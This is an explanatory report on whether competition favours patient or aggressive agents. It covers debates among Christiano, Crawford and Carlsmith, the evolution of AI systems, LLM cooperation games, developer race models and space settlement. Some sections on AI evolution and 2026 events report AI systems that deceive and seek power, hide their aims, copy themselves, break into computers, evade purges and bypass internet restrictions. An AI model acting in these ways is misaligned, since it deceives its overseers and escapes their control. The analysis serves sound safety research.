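A one-time advantage could still be large. Suppose humans control 90% of resources but devote only a fifth of their share to the long term, while a rival controls the other 10% and devotes all of it. If both sides' long-term holdings grow at the same rate and humans spend the rest, the rival eventually controls 36% rather than 10%. Dai objected that people might, on reflection, wish they had cared more about the long term, in which case they would have lost much of what they wanted by mistake.

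Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that people would have their own AI systems, which would know as much as the rival about which resources were worth having. That answer works only if those systems are as capable as the rival's and reliably serve the people who use them. Christiano himself worried that people might hand their resources to an AI system with different values because it seemed a good idea at the time.

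### The price of keeping one's values

In 2013, Dai had raised a more basic problem with Christiano's prediction, which requires humans to build planners whose values stay the same, to do so before human values change much, and to make the planners efficient enough to survive among competitors whose values drift. Dai suspected that planners with stable values might be too inefficient, although one might survive if it had no competitors.

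Christiano accepted that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. He thought people would probably handle this, with a probability above 50% but below 90%. On efficiency, he replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future seems weak in the long run and could win only through some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else.

This concession is significant because patience works slowly. In the earlier example, a patient family with 1% of all wealth needed about 230 years to reach half. If its short-sighted rivals have a 0.5% chance each year of winning permanently, the patient family has only about a 32% chance of getting that far.

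Short-sighted agents might also win out over far-sighted ones without any final victory, if preserving one's values is burdensome. A far-sighted agent that wants its successors to share its values has to choose those successors carefully, check them and perhaps avoid useful changes that might alter what they want. An agent that is content for any of its successors to hold power can skip all this.

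Suppose careless agents grow by 10% a year and careful ones by 9%, because checking their successors slows their growth by a percentage point. The careful agents' numbers halve relative to the careless ones about every 76 years. Now suppose that 2% of each careless group's members abandon its values every year. Those who keep the group's original values increase by about 7.8% a year, more slowly than the careful agents, but those who abandon them, and their successors, still grow by 10%. The careful agents therefore outgrow the followers of each original set of careless values, but the careless population as a whole still grows faster than they do.

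Writers on AI ask whether values and competition will "decouple", meaning competition will stop affecting which values survive. Those who expect this think software could copy its goals exactly, so checking successors would take almost no effort. Those who doubt it reply that the most capable AI systems are too messy for anyone to isolate a goal and copy it into a new design. Human history offers weak support for the doubters. Some countries founded colonies that later broke away but still spread much of the parent country's culture, and the most powerful societies today are not those that try hardest to stop their members' values from changing.

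Christiano would like people to decide what they want at their own pace while AI systems earn money and protect them. But he also sees a benefit in competition, because it reduces the influence of people who never think seriously about how to use their resources, or whose communities keep making the same factual errors.

Even if values eventually stop affecting who outcompetes whom, selection could remove many values first. Long-term planning can substitute for desires that help a family grow. A family that loves babies will multiply without a plan. A family that cares only about keeping a cathedral standing for a thousand years can multiply just as fast if it realises that it will need descendants to repair the roof. Families lose ground only if they lack both the helpful desires and the foresight to compensate.

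Until good planners exist, selection therefore acts mainly on what agents want. Suppose that valuing kindness to strangers reduces agents' share by 5% a generation relative to everyone else. If good planners arrive after ten generations, 60% of the original relative share will remain, compared with 0.6% if they arrive after a hundred. Foresight might then protect kindness from further losses, but it would not restore the share already lost.

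### Far-sighted fanatics

Planning ahead may win, but many people with very different values plan ahead. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests Christiano's optimism with a model of how groups spread. He divides people into "shorttermists", who care little about the future, "aligned longtermists", who care about it and roughly share Christiano's values, and fanatics, who care about it but want something Christiano would find terrible. His examples of fanatics include Nazis, Maoists and religious extremists.

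Crawford first considers a population without fanatics. Each group's share follows the replicator equation, and the aligned group starts at 1%. If it grows faster than the shorttermists by 0.5 a year, it reaches about 11% after five years and 60% after ten. He also states that with a 10% advantage, the aligned group would reach 5% within seven years. His equation instead gives about 16.5 years, as in the example at the start of this report, and a share of only about 2% after seven. The mistake does not affect the eventual result, but it makes the group seem to reach 5% in less than half the time it would take.

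He then adds one group of fanatics:

| Group | Growth rate | Share at start | After 8.4 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorttermists | 1.0 | 98.8% | 30% | Under 0.01% |
| Aligned longtermists | 1.5 | 1% | 20% | 1.2% |
| Fanatics | 1.8 | 0.2% | 50% | 98.8% |

The aligned group gains share at first because it easily outgrows the shorttermists, who make up most of the population. Its share peaks at about 20%, when the population's average growth rate reaches 1.5. After that, the group grows more slowly than average, so its share falls. By step 20, its share is almost back where it started.

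Christiano's claim about patience holds in this model because the two far-sighted groups displace everyone else. But the fanatics also displace the aligned group, so his hope that people with decent values will shape the future does not hold here. This result depends on Crawford's assumption that the fanatics grow faster. If the aligned group could copy whatever made the fanatics grow faster, the original ratio of five to one would last, and the aligned group would have 83% of the total in the long run.

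Crawford notes that fanatical movements spread quickly in times of fear because they offer a simple message, strong loyalty and a sense of belonging. People who value open-mindedness cannot copy all of these methods and remain open-minded. Fanatics may also be readier to use violence or seize power. But Crawford suggests that aligned longtermists may reason better and be more willing to compromise, which could win them allies. He doesn't measure any group's growth rate, and thinks it implausible that either fanatics or the aligned group would always grow faster.

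A group can also win in the long run even if some rival is growing faster at every moment. In another version of Crawford's model, the aligned group starts at 5% and multiplies by 1.5 each step, while ten fanatical groups share the other 95%. The fanatical groups take turns doubling, and at each step the other nine shrink to 0.8 of their size. Each fanatical group's multiplier therefore averages 0.92 over ten steps, and by then the aligned group has over 90%. Movements that surge in a crisis and then shrink would fit this pattern.

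Crawford also challenges the claim that people who care about the future will influence it more than those who do not. Aligned longtermists may hesitate to take drastic action because they know they could be wrong about the consequences or their own values. Somebody with only short-term aims may reshape institutions without worrying about either. His example is Donald Trump withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

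Such examples show that short-sighted people can greatly affect the future, but not that they will get the future they want. A farmer who drains an aquifer changes the next century more than a neighbour who saves, but the neighbour's heirs may end up owning both farms. Christiano's argument is about who ends up in control. Crawford's objection matters most where the damage is permanent, because patient people would then control a world with much less in it.

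### Values that rule out a bargain

Carlsmith separates two problems that writers on competition often confuse. Some contests leave everyone worse off, as when two countries build arsenals because each fears the other's. Both would prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement they could both trust would solve the problem. In other contests, some agents have an advantage because of what they value, and they don't want the contest to end.

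Carlsmith's main example of the latter is agents with locust-like values. Suppose two farmers compete for land, and the one with more grain can clear new fields faster. If one replants her whole harvest, the other can do the same and enjoy the proceeds later. But if the fastest way to expand is to exhaust the soil and move on, the other can copy it only by ruining the land she wanted. A farmer who values only expansion loses nothing by exhausting the soil. Carlsmith imagines the same contest in space, where a locust-like civilisation burns resources for speed.

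He argues that nobody can bargain with such agents the way they could with rivals who want the resources for something else. Even a rival who wanted only to make paperclips would agree not to waste metal. A locust-like agent might still accept some agreements, since a war that destroyed its resources could slow its growth. But nobody could persuade it to consume more slowly, because it wants to consume fast.

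Agents who value growth for its own sake never have to decide when to stop accumulating resources. A patient agent with other goals gathers resources to use them eventually. If it spends 1% of its wealth a year on what it values while an otherwise identical rival spends nothing, its wealth halves relative to the rival's every 69 years. If competition never ends, the patient agent must either fall behind its rival or keep postponing the spending. Copying a rival's strategy therefore works best when the contest has an end, after which the agent can safely spend what it has won.

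Carlsmith lists other ways in which agents with good values could be unable to copy their rivals:

- They may refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
- The most competitive strategy may itself cause suffering or require tyranny.
- They may have to protect frail human beings, whom a rival can threaten.
- A rival that does not mind if its values change can save the cost of preventing this.
- Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.
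- Agents who reflect less may act sooner, even if they are making mistakes by their own standards.

Some of these could work the other way. A rival might have taboos of its own, or something fragile to protect. Refusing to cheat can also be an advantage in repeated dealings, because it makes others willing to cooperate. Carlsmith admits that he can choose whichever rival has the advantage, and that it would be surprising if no possible set of values gave an advantage. He also doubts that agents can be ranked on a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land.

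Carlsmith's argument therefore shows that values can affect who wins, but not that locust-like agents would arise. He thinks that if they did, the best futures would require someone to restrict competition, although he finds the power this would take frightening. He is also unsure how bad a locust-like world would be, because its inhabitants might still need intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems, and consciousness might come with that intelligence.

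### What patient agents would want

Christiano's optimism also depended on what he thought people want for the distant future: that their long-term preferences resemble their stated moral views, and that most of these would turn out to be compatible after reflection. If people bargained successfully, he expected a future perhaps ten times worse than one that followed his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted that his impressions came mostly from academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

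He also suspected that altruists would create most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. Self-interested people have little reason to create large populations or to ensure that future people enjoy their lives. His claim requires altruists to create more than 99 times as much value per unit of resources as everyone else. It also assumes that nobody uses resources to do great harm. If fanatics controlled 10% of resources and created suffering as efficiently as the altruists created happiness, they would do ten times as much harm as the altruists did good.

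Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* builds on an earlier essay, which argued that without serious, coordinated efforts to promote the best outcomes, only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that such futures are not necessarily very unlikely, since people may aim for them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed to build them.

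Patience would help fanatics pursue their goals for centuries, as it would help people who want a good future. Good intentions might not be enough either. Crawford points out that aligned longtermists could have sole control of a powerful AI system and still fail to give it their values, or succeed and later regret those values.

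## Does competition among AI systems reward patience or aggression?

People who fail to give one AI system their values might still get a good outcome if competition among many systems favoured those that cooperate. Whether it would depends partly on what is competing. An AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training. An agent is a model together with the instructions, memory and tools that let it act. Developers are the companies that train models and sell access to them. Selection could act on any of these:

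| | What varies | What passes on | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Size, training data, training method | Exact copies, or methods and data reused in a successor | Number of copies running |
| Agents | Instructions, tools, the model inside | Text and code that people or programs copy and edit | Amount of work users give them |
| Developers | Speed, caution, business strategy | Staff, habits and code | Revenue and computing power |

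Each row meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and differential success, but the process differs from biological evolution. Copies of weights are normally exact, so most new variation comes from engineers rather than copying errors. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that AI systems could also inherit improvements acquired during use, which most organisms cannot do.

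*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024) argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more. Developers also borrow from each other, so one system can descend from several lineages. Suppose one developer finds a method that makes its systems' growth rate 0.1 per year higher than its rivals'. If the rivals all copy the method after three months, the ratio of the developer's systems to theirs will have risen by only about 2.5%, even though everyone now uses the method.

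### Breeders and what they select

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that selection will favour selfish AI systems, meaning those that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He expects companies and armed forces to hand over more and more decisions to AI, because those that refuse will lose to rivals. He also expects them to keep and copy the systems that serve them best, which he thinks will tend to deceive people, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

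Suppose one firm's agent never breaks the law, while another's does so whenever it expects to profit. If an offence brings in 100 and carries a 10% chance of a fine of 500, the second agent gains 50 on average each time, which gives other firms a reason to copy it. With a fine of 1,500, the same offence would lose 50 on average, so whether selection favours the lawbreaking agent depends on the law and how well the authorities enforce it.

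Hendrycks doubts that the usual sources of cooperation would protect people. Reciprocity works only while people have something to offer, and kin selection would lead AI systems to favour each other. But his argument is about selfishness rather than impatience, and a selfish system could also be patient, for example by hiding its aims for ten years while it gathered resources.

Boudry and Friederich reply that selection need not produce selfishness when people choose which individuals breed. Dogs vary, inherit their temperaments and reproduce at different rates, but breeders have made most of them friendly by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated in this sense because developers decide which ones to release and try to remove those that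 deceive or seek power. They do not claim this makes AI safe, since an army could breed lethal systems just as people have bred fighting dogs.

A later essay, *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), claims that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. Caged hens are a counterexample, because farmers who deliberately breed from the best layers can end up with more bullies. A company that keeps whichever AI sales agent earns the most could end up with one that misleads customers. Developers could judge an agent by how everyone it deals with fares, as well as by its own results, just as Muir selected whole cages.

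Competition also limits what breeders can select for. If a more obedient system is less useful, a developer that insists on obedience may lose customers to one that doesn't. Boudry answers that customers want safe products, noting that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely. But people have less reason to avoid a product whose harm falls on others or appears years later than to avoid an airline whose planes crash. Boudry also says nuclear power became safer mainly because the public feared radiation. That suggests political pressure can make a competitive industry safer, but not that competition does so on its own.

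The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. For example, if a system fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses, a developer that tests it 10,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. At a million uses a day, the system would fail about ten times daily.

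Many people can also breed AI systems, because anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public. Müller and colleagues object that some of these people will select for holding users' attention or evading filters, whatever the original developer wanted. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that they are still breeders, and that breeders with different aims should produce many kinds of system, as they have with dogs. He is probably right that variety makes a single selfish type less likely to take over. But a system bred to evade filters is dangerous even if people directed its evolution.

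### If systems escape their breeders

Both sides agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves and competed without human control, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers to make the copies. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

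Attempts to remove such systems could leave survivors that are harder to remove. Suppose one copy in 1,000 is good at hiding, and each purge deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of those that hide well. The copies that hide well would make up about 5% of the survivors after one purge and 71% after two. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. This comparison may understate the threat from AI systems, because most computer viruses cannot plan.

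Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot act on the difference between breeding and an ecosystem unless they can measure it. They propose assessing whether a whole agentic system can evolve, as well as what the model inside it can do.

Boudry and Friederich suggest that even intelligent systems that escaped human control might plan their own successors rather than evolve blindly. Christiano's argument would then apply to these systems, so selection would favour those that cared most about the distant future, whether or not they were kind to people.

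### When many AI systems would cooperate

Selfish systems may cooperate if they benefit from it. In a talk in December 2025, Millidge argued that even intense competition need not leave a world of identical systems that care only about multiplying. Plankton compete in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has replaced the rest. When one kind becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. He thinks human kindness and anger at cheats came from competition, because people in groups could defeat people who fought alone.

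Millidge expects AI systems to develop similar values only if they have roughly similar power and can gain from trade. Their power must be similar enough that a coalition can restrain any member. A system with 30% of all computing power might be stronger than any single rival, but the others could stop it by acting together. They probably could not stop one with 80%. Systems cannot gain from trade if their aims are completely opposed.

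The systems must also meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved, so that a cheat loses more from a bad reputation than it gained by cheating. They must be able to detect and punish cheats. Millidge adds that they need to communicate well and have limited computing power. A system that could always work out the best moment to cheat would not need a general rule against cheating.

These conditions protect only those who meet them. If humans had little power and nothing to trade, AI systems could ignore them while cooperating closely with each other. Millidge suggests giving good values to as many AI systems as possible, and connecting human brains directly to computers so that people can take part.

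### What changes when agents are software

An AI system's ability to copy itself makes it easier to cooperate within a group. Millidge gives the example of a pharaoh who sends a general to conquer new land and risks being overthrown by him. An AI system could instead send a copy of itself with the same aims. He thinks such problems of trust are the main limit on the size of empires, so removing them could produce much larger powers. But the same trust would also help copies attack outsiders. Copying could weaken reputations too, because a system that cheated might return under a new identity.

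Rival AI systems could avoid some wars by merging. If the rivals in McBride and Skaperdas's game merged into one system that pursued both sets of aims, they could save the 60 out of every 100 they spend on arms. The stronger rival would presumably demand more weight for its aims, so past aggression might still bring an advantage. If mergers continued until one system remained, no outside coalition could restrain it. Millidge also warns that parts of a merged system might multiply for their own benefit, as cancer cells do.

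AI systems may be able to read each other's code or internal states, which would make cheating harder to hide. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that reading each other's code could allow players to cooperate even if they meet only once. Suppose a program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, but if one player changes its code to cheat, the other defects. Neither player needs to be patient, because there are no later rounds to wait for.

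However, real AI models are much harder to interpret than a few lines of code, and a system might show a rival one set of weights and run another. Inspection favours cooperation most reliably when each system can inspect the other. One-sided inspection could encourage aggression, because if A can read B's plans but B cannot read A's, A knows when an attack would succeed.

AI systems may also outlast people. Millidge expects this to make cooperation more valuable, since a system could remember a betrayal for decades and would never reach a last round in which it could cheat without retaliation. But he worries that two systems with one goal each, such as making paperclips and making staplers, would have less to trade than two people with many interests. As in McBride and Skaperdas's game, a long future could also encourage war if one system could permanently eliminate another.

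### Patience that designers choose

Programmers can set an AI agent's patience directly. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, they usually give the agent a discount factor, which reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. Tannira and Bettencourt observe that programmers mostly choose this number for computational convenience. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%. An agent with this factor ignores almost everything more than a quarter of an hour away if each step takes a second, but can plan over months if each step takes a day.

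Developers often train language models without discounting rewards within a task, so rewards count equally until the task ends and anything later counts for nothing. An agent trained this way might work steadily for a week while giving no weight to the following month. Customers who want agents to complete long projects give developers a reason to train them on longer tasks, so the market may select for a kind of patience. But the agent would be patient only on the customer's behalf and only until the job ended, which is much weaker than concern for the distant future.

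Selection on copies could instead favour impatience while the number of AI systems is growing quickly. Under Robson and colleagues' rule for animals, mortality and population growth both reduce the value of later offspring. Suppose users replace half of all AI systems every year, but the total number still doubles. A copy made next year is worth a quarter of a copy made now (0.5 divided by 2). Copying removes the halving that Rogers attributed to sexual reproduction, but replacement and growth matter far more here. If the number stopped growing and users replaced only 5% of systems a year, a copy made next year would be worth 95% of one made now.

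A system that waits to multiply is therefore at its greatest disadvantage during a boom. This applies only to when a system copies itself. A system that owned assets might still gain by waiting, as an investor does.

### How language models play

Researchers have tested some of these ideas by having language models play games. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents shared a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they discussed their plans and decided how much to catch, and the remaining fish then doubled, up to the original 100 tonnes. If each agent took 10 tonnes a month, the lake would always recover and each would catch 120 tonnes in a year, but if each took 20 in the first month, they would empty the lake.

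Most models emptied the lake. Even the best model kept a shared resource going for the full 12 months in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Piatti and colleagues suspected that many models could not work out the long-term effects of their catches. If so, those models' overfishing is not evidence that they were impatient.

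*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) added selection. Agents could give resources to others, who received twice what the donor gave up, and could see how their partners had recently behaved. After each generation, the agents with the highest scores survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. Groups using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most on average, followed by those using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and then those using OpenAI's GPT-4o. All the groups faced the same rules, so the choice of model affected whether cooperation evolved.

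Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, studied how the expected length of a game affects competition. They entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. Strategies that scored well became more common in the next generation. The researchers varied the chance that a game would end after each round, which also made it harder for models to rely on memorised answers.

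When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, games averaged only 1.3 rounds, too short for the threat of retaliation to make cooperation worthwhile. Google's model cooperated about 2% of the time in these games, while OpenAI's cooperated about 96% of the time and lost heavily. Anthropic's model was the most likely to resume cooperating after a betrayal. The models wrote nearly 32,000 explanations of their moves, in which they often discussed how long the game might last and what the opponent was likely to do.

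In this tournament, defection did better when games were short, and a model that kept cooperating did poorly. This agrees with the theory of repeated games. However, it shows how models respond to the length of a game, not how much they value later rewards.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write complete strategies instead of choosing each move. They requested aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, then simulated how each kind would spread. Which kind did well depended on which model wrote the strategies. Selection could therefore produce different results among agents built on different models, even if people gave them the same instructions.

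More reasoning does not reliably make models more cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado gave each model 100 points to keep or put into a pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. In a group of four, a model that contributes gets back only 50 of its 100 points, but everyone ends up with 200 if all contribute. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed 20%.

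Keeping the points is the selfish choice in a single round, so o1 may have understood the game better. But Piedrahita and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), where models played repeatedly and could punish free-riders. The o1 models struggled to cooperate, while some models that did not reason at length sustained high levels of cooperation. This is evidence against Millidge's hope that smarter systems will recognise the benefits of cooperation more readily than people do, but it is not strong evidence, because developers have since released far more capable models.

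### Learned play and selected behaviour

Language models learn from text that includes accounts of Axelrod's tournaments, advice about fairness and stories about betrayal. Developers then train the models further to produce the behaviour they want. A model may therefore cooperate because it is imitating people or following its training, or defect because it is repeating a textbook. Boudry similarly thinks models often deceive people in tests because the test resembles a story in which a character would lie.

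Experiments without inheritance, such as GovSim, show how existing models behave but not what selection would produce. Payne and Alloui-Cros came closer to testing selection by making successful players more common, but only the strategies they had entered could spread. Vallinder and Hughes let new strategies develop from old ones, but the model that wrote the strategies never changed. None of these experiments let models with different discount rates reproduce and compete, so they do not show whether selection would make AI systems more patient.

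A direct test would give agents heritable discount factors and let them save, trade and fight over resources for many generations. Researchers could then change one condition at a time, such as whether a defeated agent can return.

### The race between developers

Developers choose which systems to train and release, so pressure on them may matter more than competition among the systems. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this pressure as a race between several teams to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a capability between 0 and 1 and chooses a level of safety, s, also between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

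A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity, or how much a team dislikes losing to a rival. Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. A rival that wants to overtake the leader must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It will not try to overtake as long as

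s ≤ Δ/e

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can maintain a level of 0.4. The lead is usually smaller when more teams compete. If capabilities are random, the average gap between the best two teams falls from one third with two teams to one eleventh with ten.

Patience makes no difference in this model because every payoff arrives after the race, so a higher discount rate reduces them all in the same proportion. Two teams that cared deeply about the next thousand years could still take enormous risks if each thought the other's victory would be almost as bad as a disaster.

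Events in 2026 partly fit the model. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the promise in February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the model's rule that a developer can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

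In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

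Later that month, OpenAI paused much of the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

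Armstrong and colleagues' model does not predict this kind of restraint very well, because its teams suffer from an unsafe system only if that system wins the race. Real developers can suffer much sooner, because an agent that exceeds its limits can damage their computers, drive away customers and attract regulators. Boudry could fairly cite OpenAI's decisions as examples of breeders rejecting a dangerous animal. But OpenAI made them after noticing failures, so they are weak evidence of how developers would treat a useful system whose faults were hidden.

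On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that called for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. But the companies meet several of Millidge's conditions because they are few, deal with each other repeatedly and have reputations to protect. Auditors and resident evaluators could supply the missing condition by revealing who breaks a promise, if they have enough access and can publish what they find.

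How much a developer loses by keeping such a promise depends on how long an early lead lasts. Suppose rivals double their business every year and one developer stops growing for three months to make its systems safer. Relative to its rivals, it ends up about 16% smaller than if it hadn't paused, and it can recover if its systems prove more reliable. But if the first company to build a sufficiently powerful system could shut out all the others, the developer could lose its entire business by pausing for the same three months.

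## Which civilisations would win a race to settle space?

A developer that pauses for three months can catch up unless its rivals' early lead is permanent. In space, an early lead might well be permanent, because the first settlers to reach an empty star could use it up or keep everyone else out. Nobody has observed any civilisation except our own, so writers who ask whether such a race favours haste or patience rely on models, evidence from animals that have spread across continents, and astronomers' failure to find anything artificial in the sky.

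### A race without property rights

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagines settlers who reach a star, multiply there and send ships to other stars, where their descendants do the same. He assumes that settlers vary in what they value, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that an empty star belongs to whoever arrives first. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that expansion has lasted long enough for selection to take effect.

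In a race to settle space, the settlers at the frontier are descended from those who got there fastest. A line of colonies that travels more slowly falls behind, whatever its reasons. The frontier eventually advances at the highest average speed that any line can sustain, counting both flights and stopovers.

Suppose each flight covers 10 light years at half the speed of light, so it takes 20 years, and only one ship in eight survives. A new colony starts with enough wealth to build one ship, and its wealth doubles every ten years. After 30 years it can build eight ships, of which one, on average, will survive to found another colony. If it spends everything on ships then, its line of colonies advances 10 light years every 50 years. If it launches any sooner, fewer than one ship will survive on average, and its line will probably die out.

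Another colony keeps half of its wealth to build a lasting home. It needs 40 years to afford eight ships, so its line advances 10 light years every 60 years. After 3,000 years, this line is 500 light years from home, while settlers from the first line, who kept nothing back, hold the frontier at 600 light years.

These settlers would be impatient to reach stars but patient about some investments. A colony founded ten years late can catch up only by launching after ten fewer years of growth, when it can build four ships instead of eight. It can then expect half as many descendants at the front. Selection therefore favours settlers who treat a ten-year delay in reaching a star as halving the star's value, a discount rate of about 7% a year. But a colony at the front in a million years counts as much as one at the front today, so Hanson says that settlers would have "infinite patience" for any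 investment whose returns keep up with the front. While stripping every star they passed, they would also fund research for a thousand years on those terms.

He also finds that settlers should stay at a star at least until growth there begins to slow, because while growth is accelerating they do better to stay longer and then fly farther. This resembles Tannira and Bettencourt's rule for when to collect a growing reward.

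It is less clear what happens behind the front. Hanson expects few settlers to remain there, and compares settlement to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks. Slower settlers might then live on what the first wave left. In the example, the slower line has reached 58% as much volume as the faster one. Hanson says the paper's most serious omission may be that it neglects these slower waves. His result therefore predicts who will be at the edge of settled space, but not who will eventually hold most of the stars.

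Selection also needs many generations. Settlers who fly 10 light years at a time cross 100,000 light years in 10,000 generations, but those who fly 10,000 light years at a time need only ten. In ten generations, a type that starts at 1% of the population, with a growth rate 0.1 per generation higher than the rest, reaches only 2.7%. *Space races* makes this point about Hanson's model and suggests that settlers who travel long distances between stops may behave differently.

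### Toads at the front

Cane toads are the best-known case of selection at a frontier. People brought them to Australia in the 1930s. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) reports that their rate of spread rose from about 15 to 60 km a year over 80 years. Toads at the front travel faster and farther than those in long-settled areas, and their offspring inherit the difference.

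Phillips, Brown and colleagues suggested in *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads* (2006) that Australia's cane toads had evolved to disperse faster. Richard Shine, one of the researchers, explained in The Register's *Oz cane toads stretch their legs* (2006) that toads with longer legs move faster, reach new areas first and are more common at the invasion front.

The change in the toads' leg length was more complicated than it first seemed. *It is lonely at the front* reports that their legs became shorter relative to their bodies as they crossed Australia, and then longer again near the front. Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues (2010), in *Locomotor performance in an invasive species*, found that toads from the front had more endurance than others but were no faster. The evidence that the toads evolved is stronger, because *The accelerating anuran* reports that toads from the front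 and toads from elsewhere still moved differently when researchers raised them in the same conditions.

Faster dispersal could evolve at a frontier even if it did not help toads survive or breed. The fastest toads in each generation reach the front together, so they breed with each other, and some of their offspring are faster still. Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011) call this process "spatial sorting" in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*.

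*Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* notes that laboratory experiments have confirmed this prediction. In 2016, Jennifer Williams and colleagues let thale cress, a small weed, spread through rows of pots for six generations. In continuous habitat, populations that could evolve spread 11% farther than populations that could not. They spread 200% farther where the gaps between patches were widest, which is more like the spacing of stars.

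Organisms that evolve to spread faster can become worse at competing in places they have already settled. In 2013, Dave van Ditmarsch and colleagues repeatedly grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* on plates where it could swarm outwards. Mutants with several tails instead of one evolved and swarmed faster than their ancestor. But they were worse at forming biofilms, the dense mats in which these bacteria often live, and the ancestor outcompeted them there. If settlers in space face the same trade-off, fast ones could claim new territory first and later lose it to slower ones.

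### Do fast growers collapse?

Some astronomers expect selection to favour restraint instead. Hanson quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued in 1983 that violent civilisations destroy themselves soon after inventing powerful enough weapons. Those that last long enough to settle the galaxy would therefore be the least aggressive.

In 2009, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum made a similar argument about growth to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of aliens although the universe is old enough for them to have spread widely. They proposed that civilisations cannot keep growing exponentially, because they exhaust their resources and collapse. The surviving civilisations would grow slowly or not at all, and we would not expect to see them from Earth.

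This argument is strong for a species that lives on one planet, but weaker once it has colonies. In the worked example, a colony that collapses after launching its ships does not slow the front. If one colony in five collapses before launching, each colony needs to build ten ships rather than eight to expect a successful successor. That takes about three more years and slows the front by only 6%.

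Collapse would stop expansion if most colonies ran out of resources before they could build enough ships, or if they all failed together. Distance makes a shared failure less likely, as it did for the bold type that lived in two valleys. Distance also removes the pressure that produced restraint in bacteria, because frontier settlers can move away from the damage they cause. A civilisation might therefore need restraint to survive until its first launch, after which selection would favour speed.

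### Waiting for a colder universe

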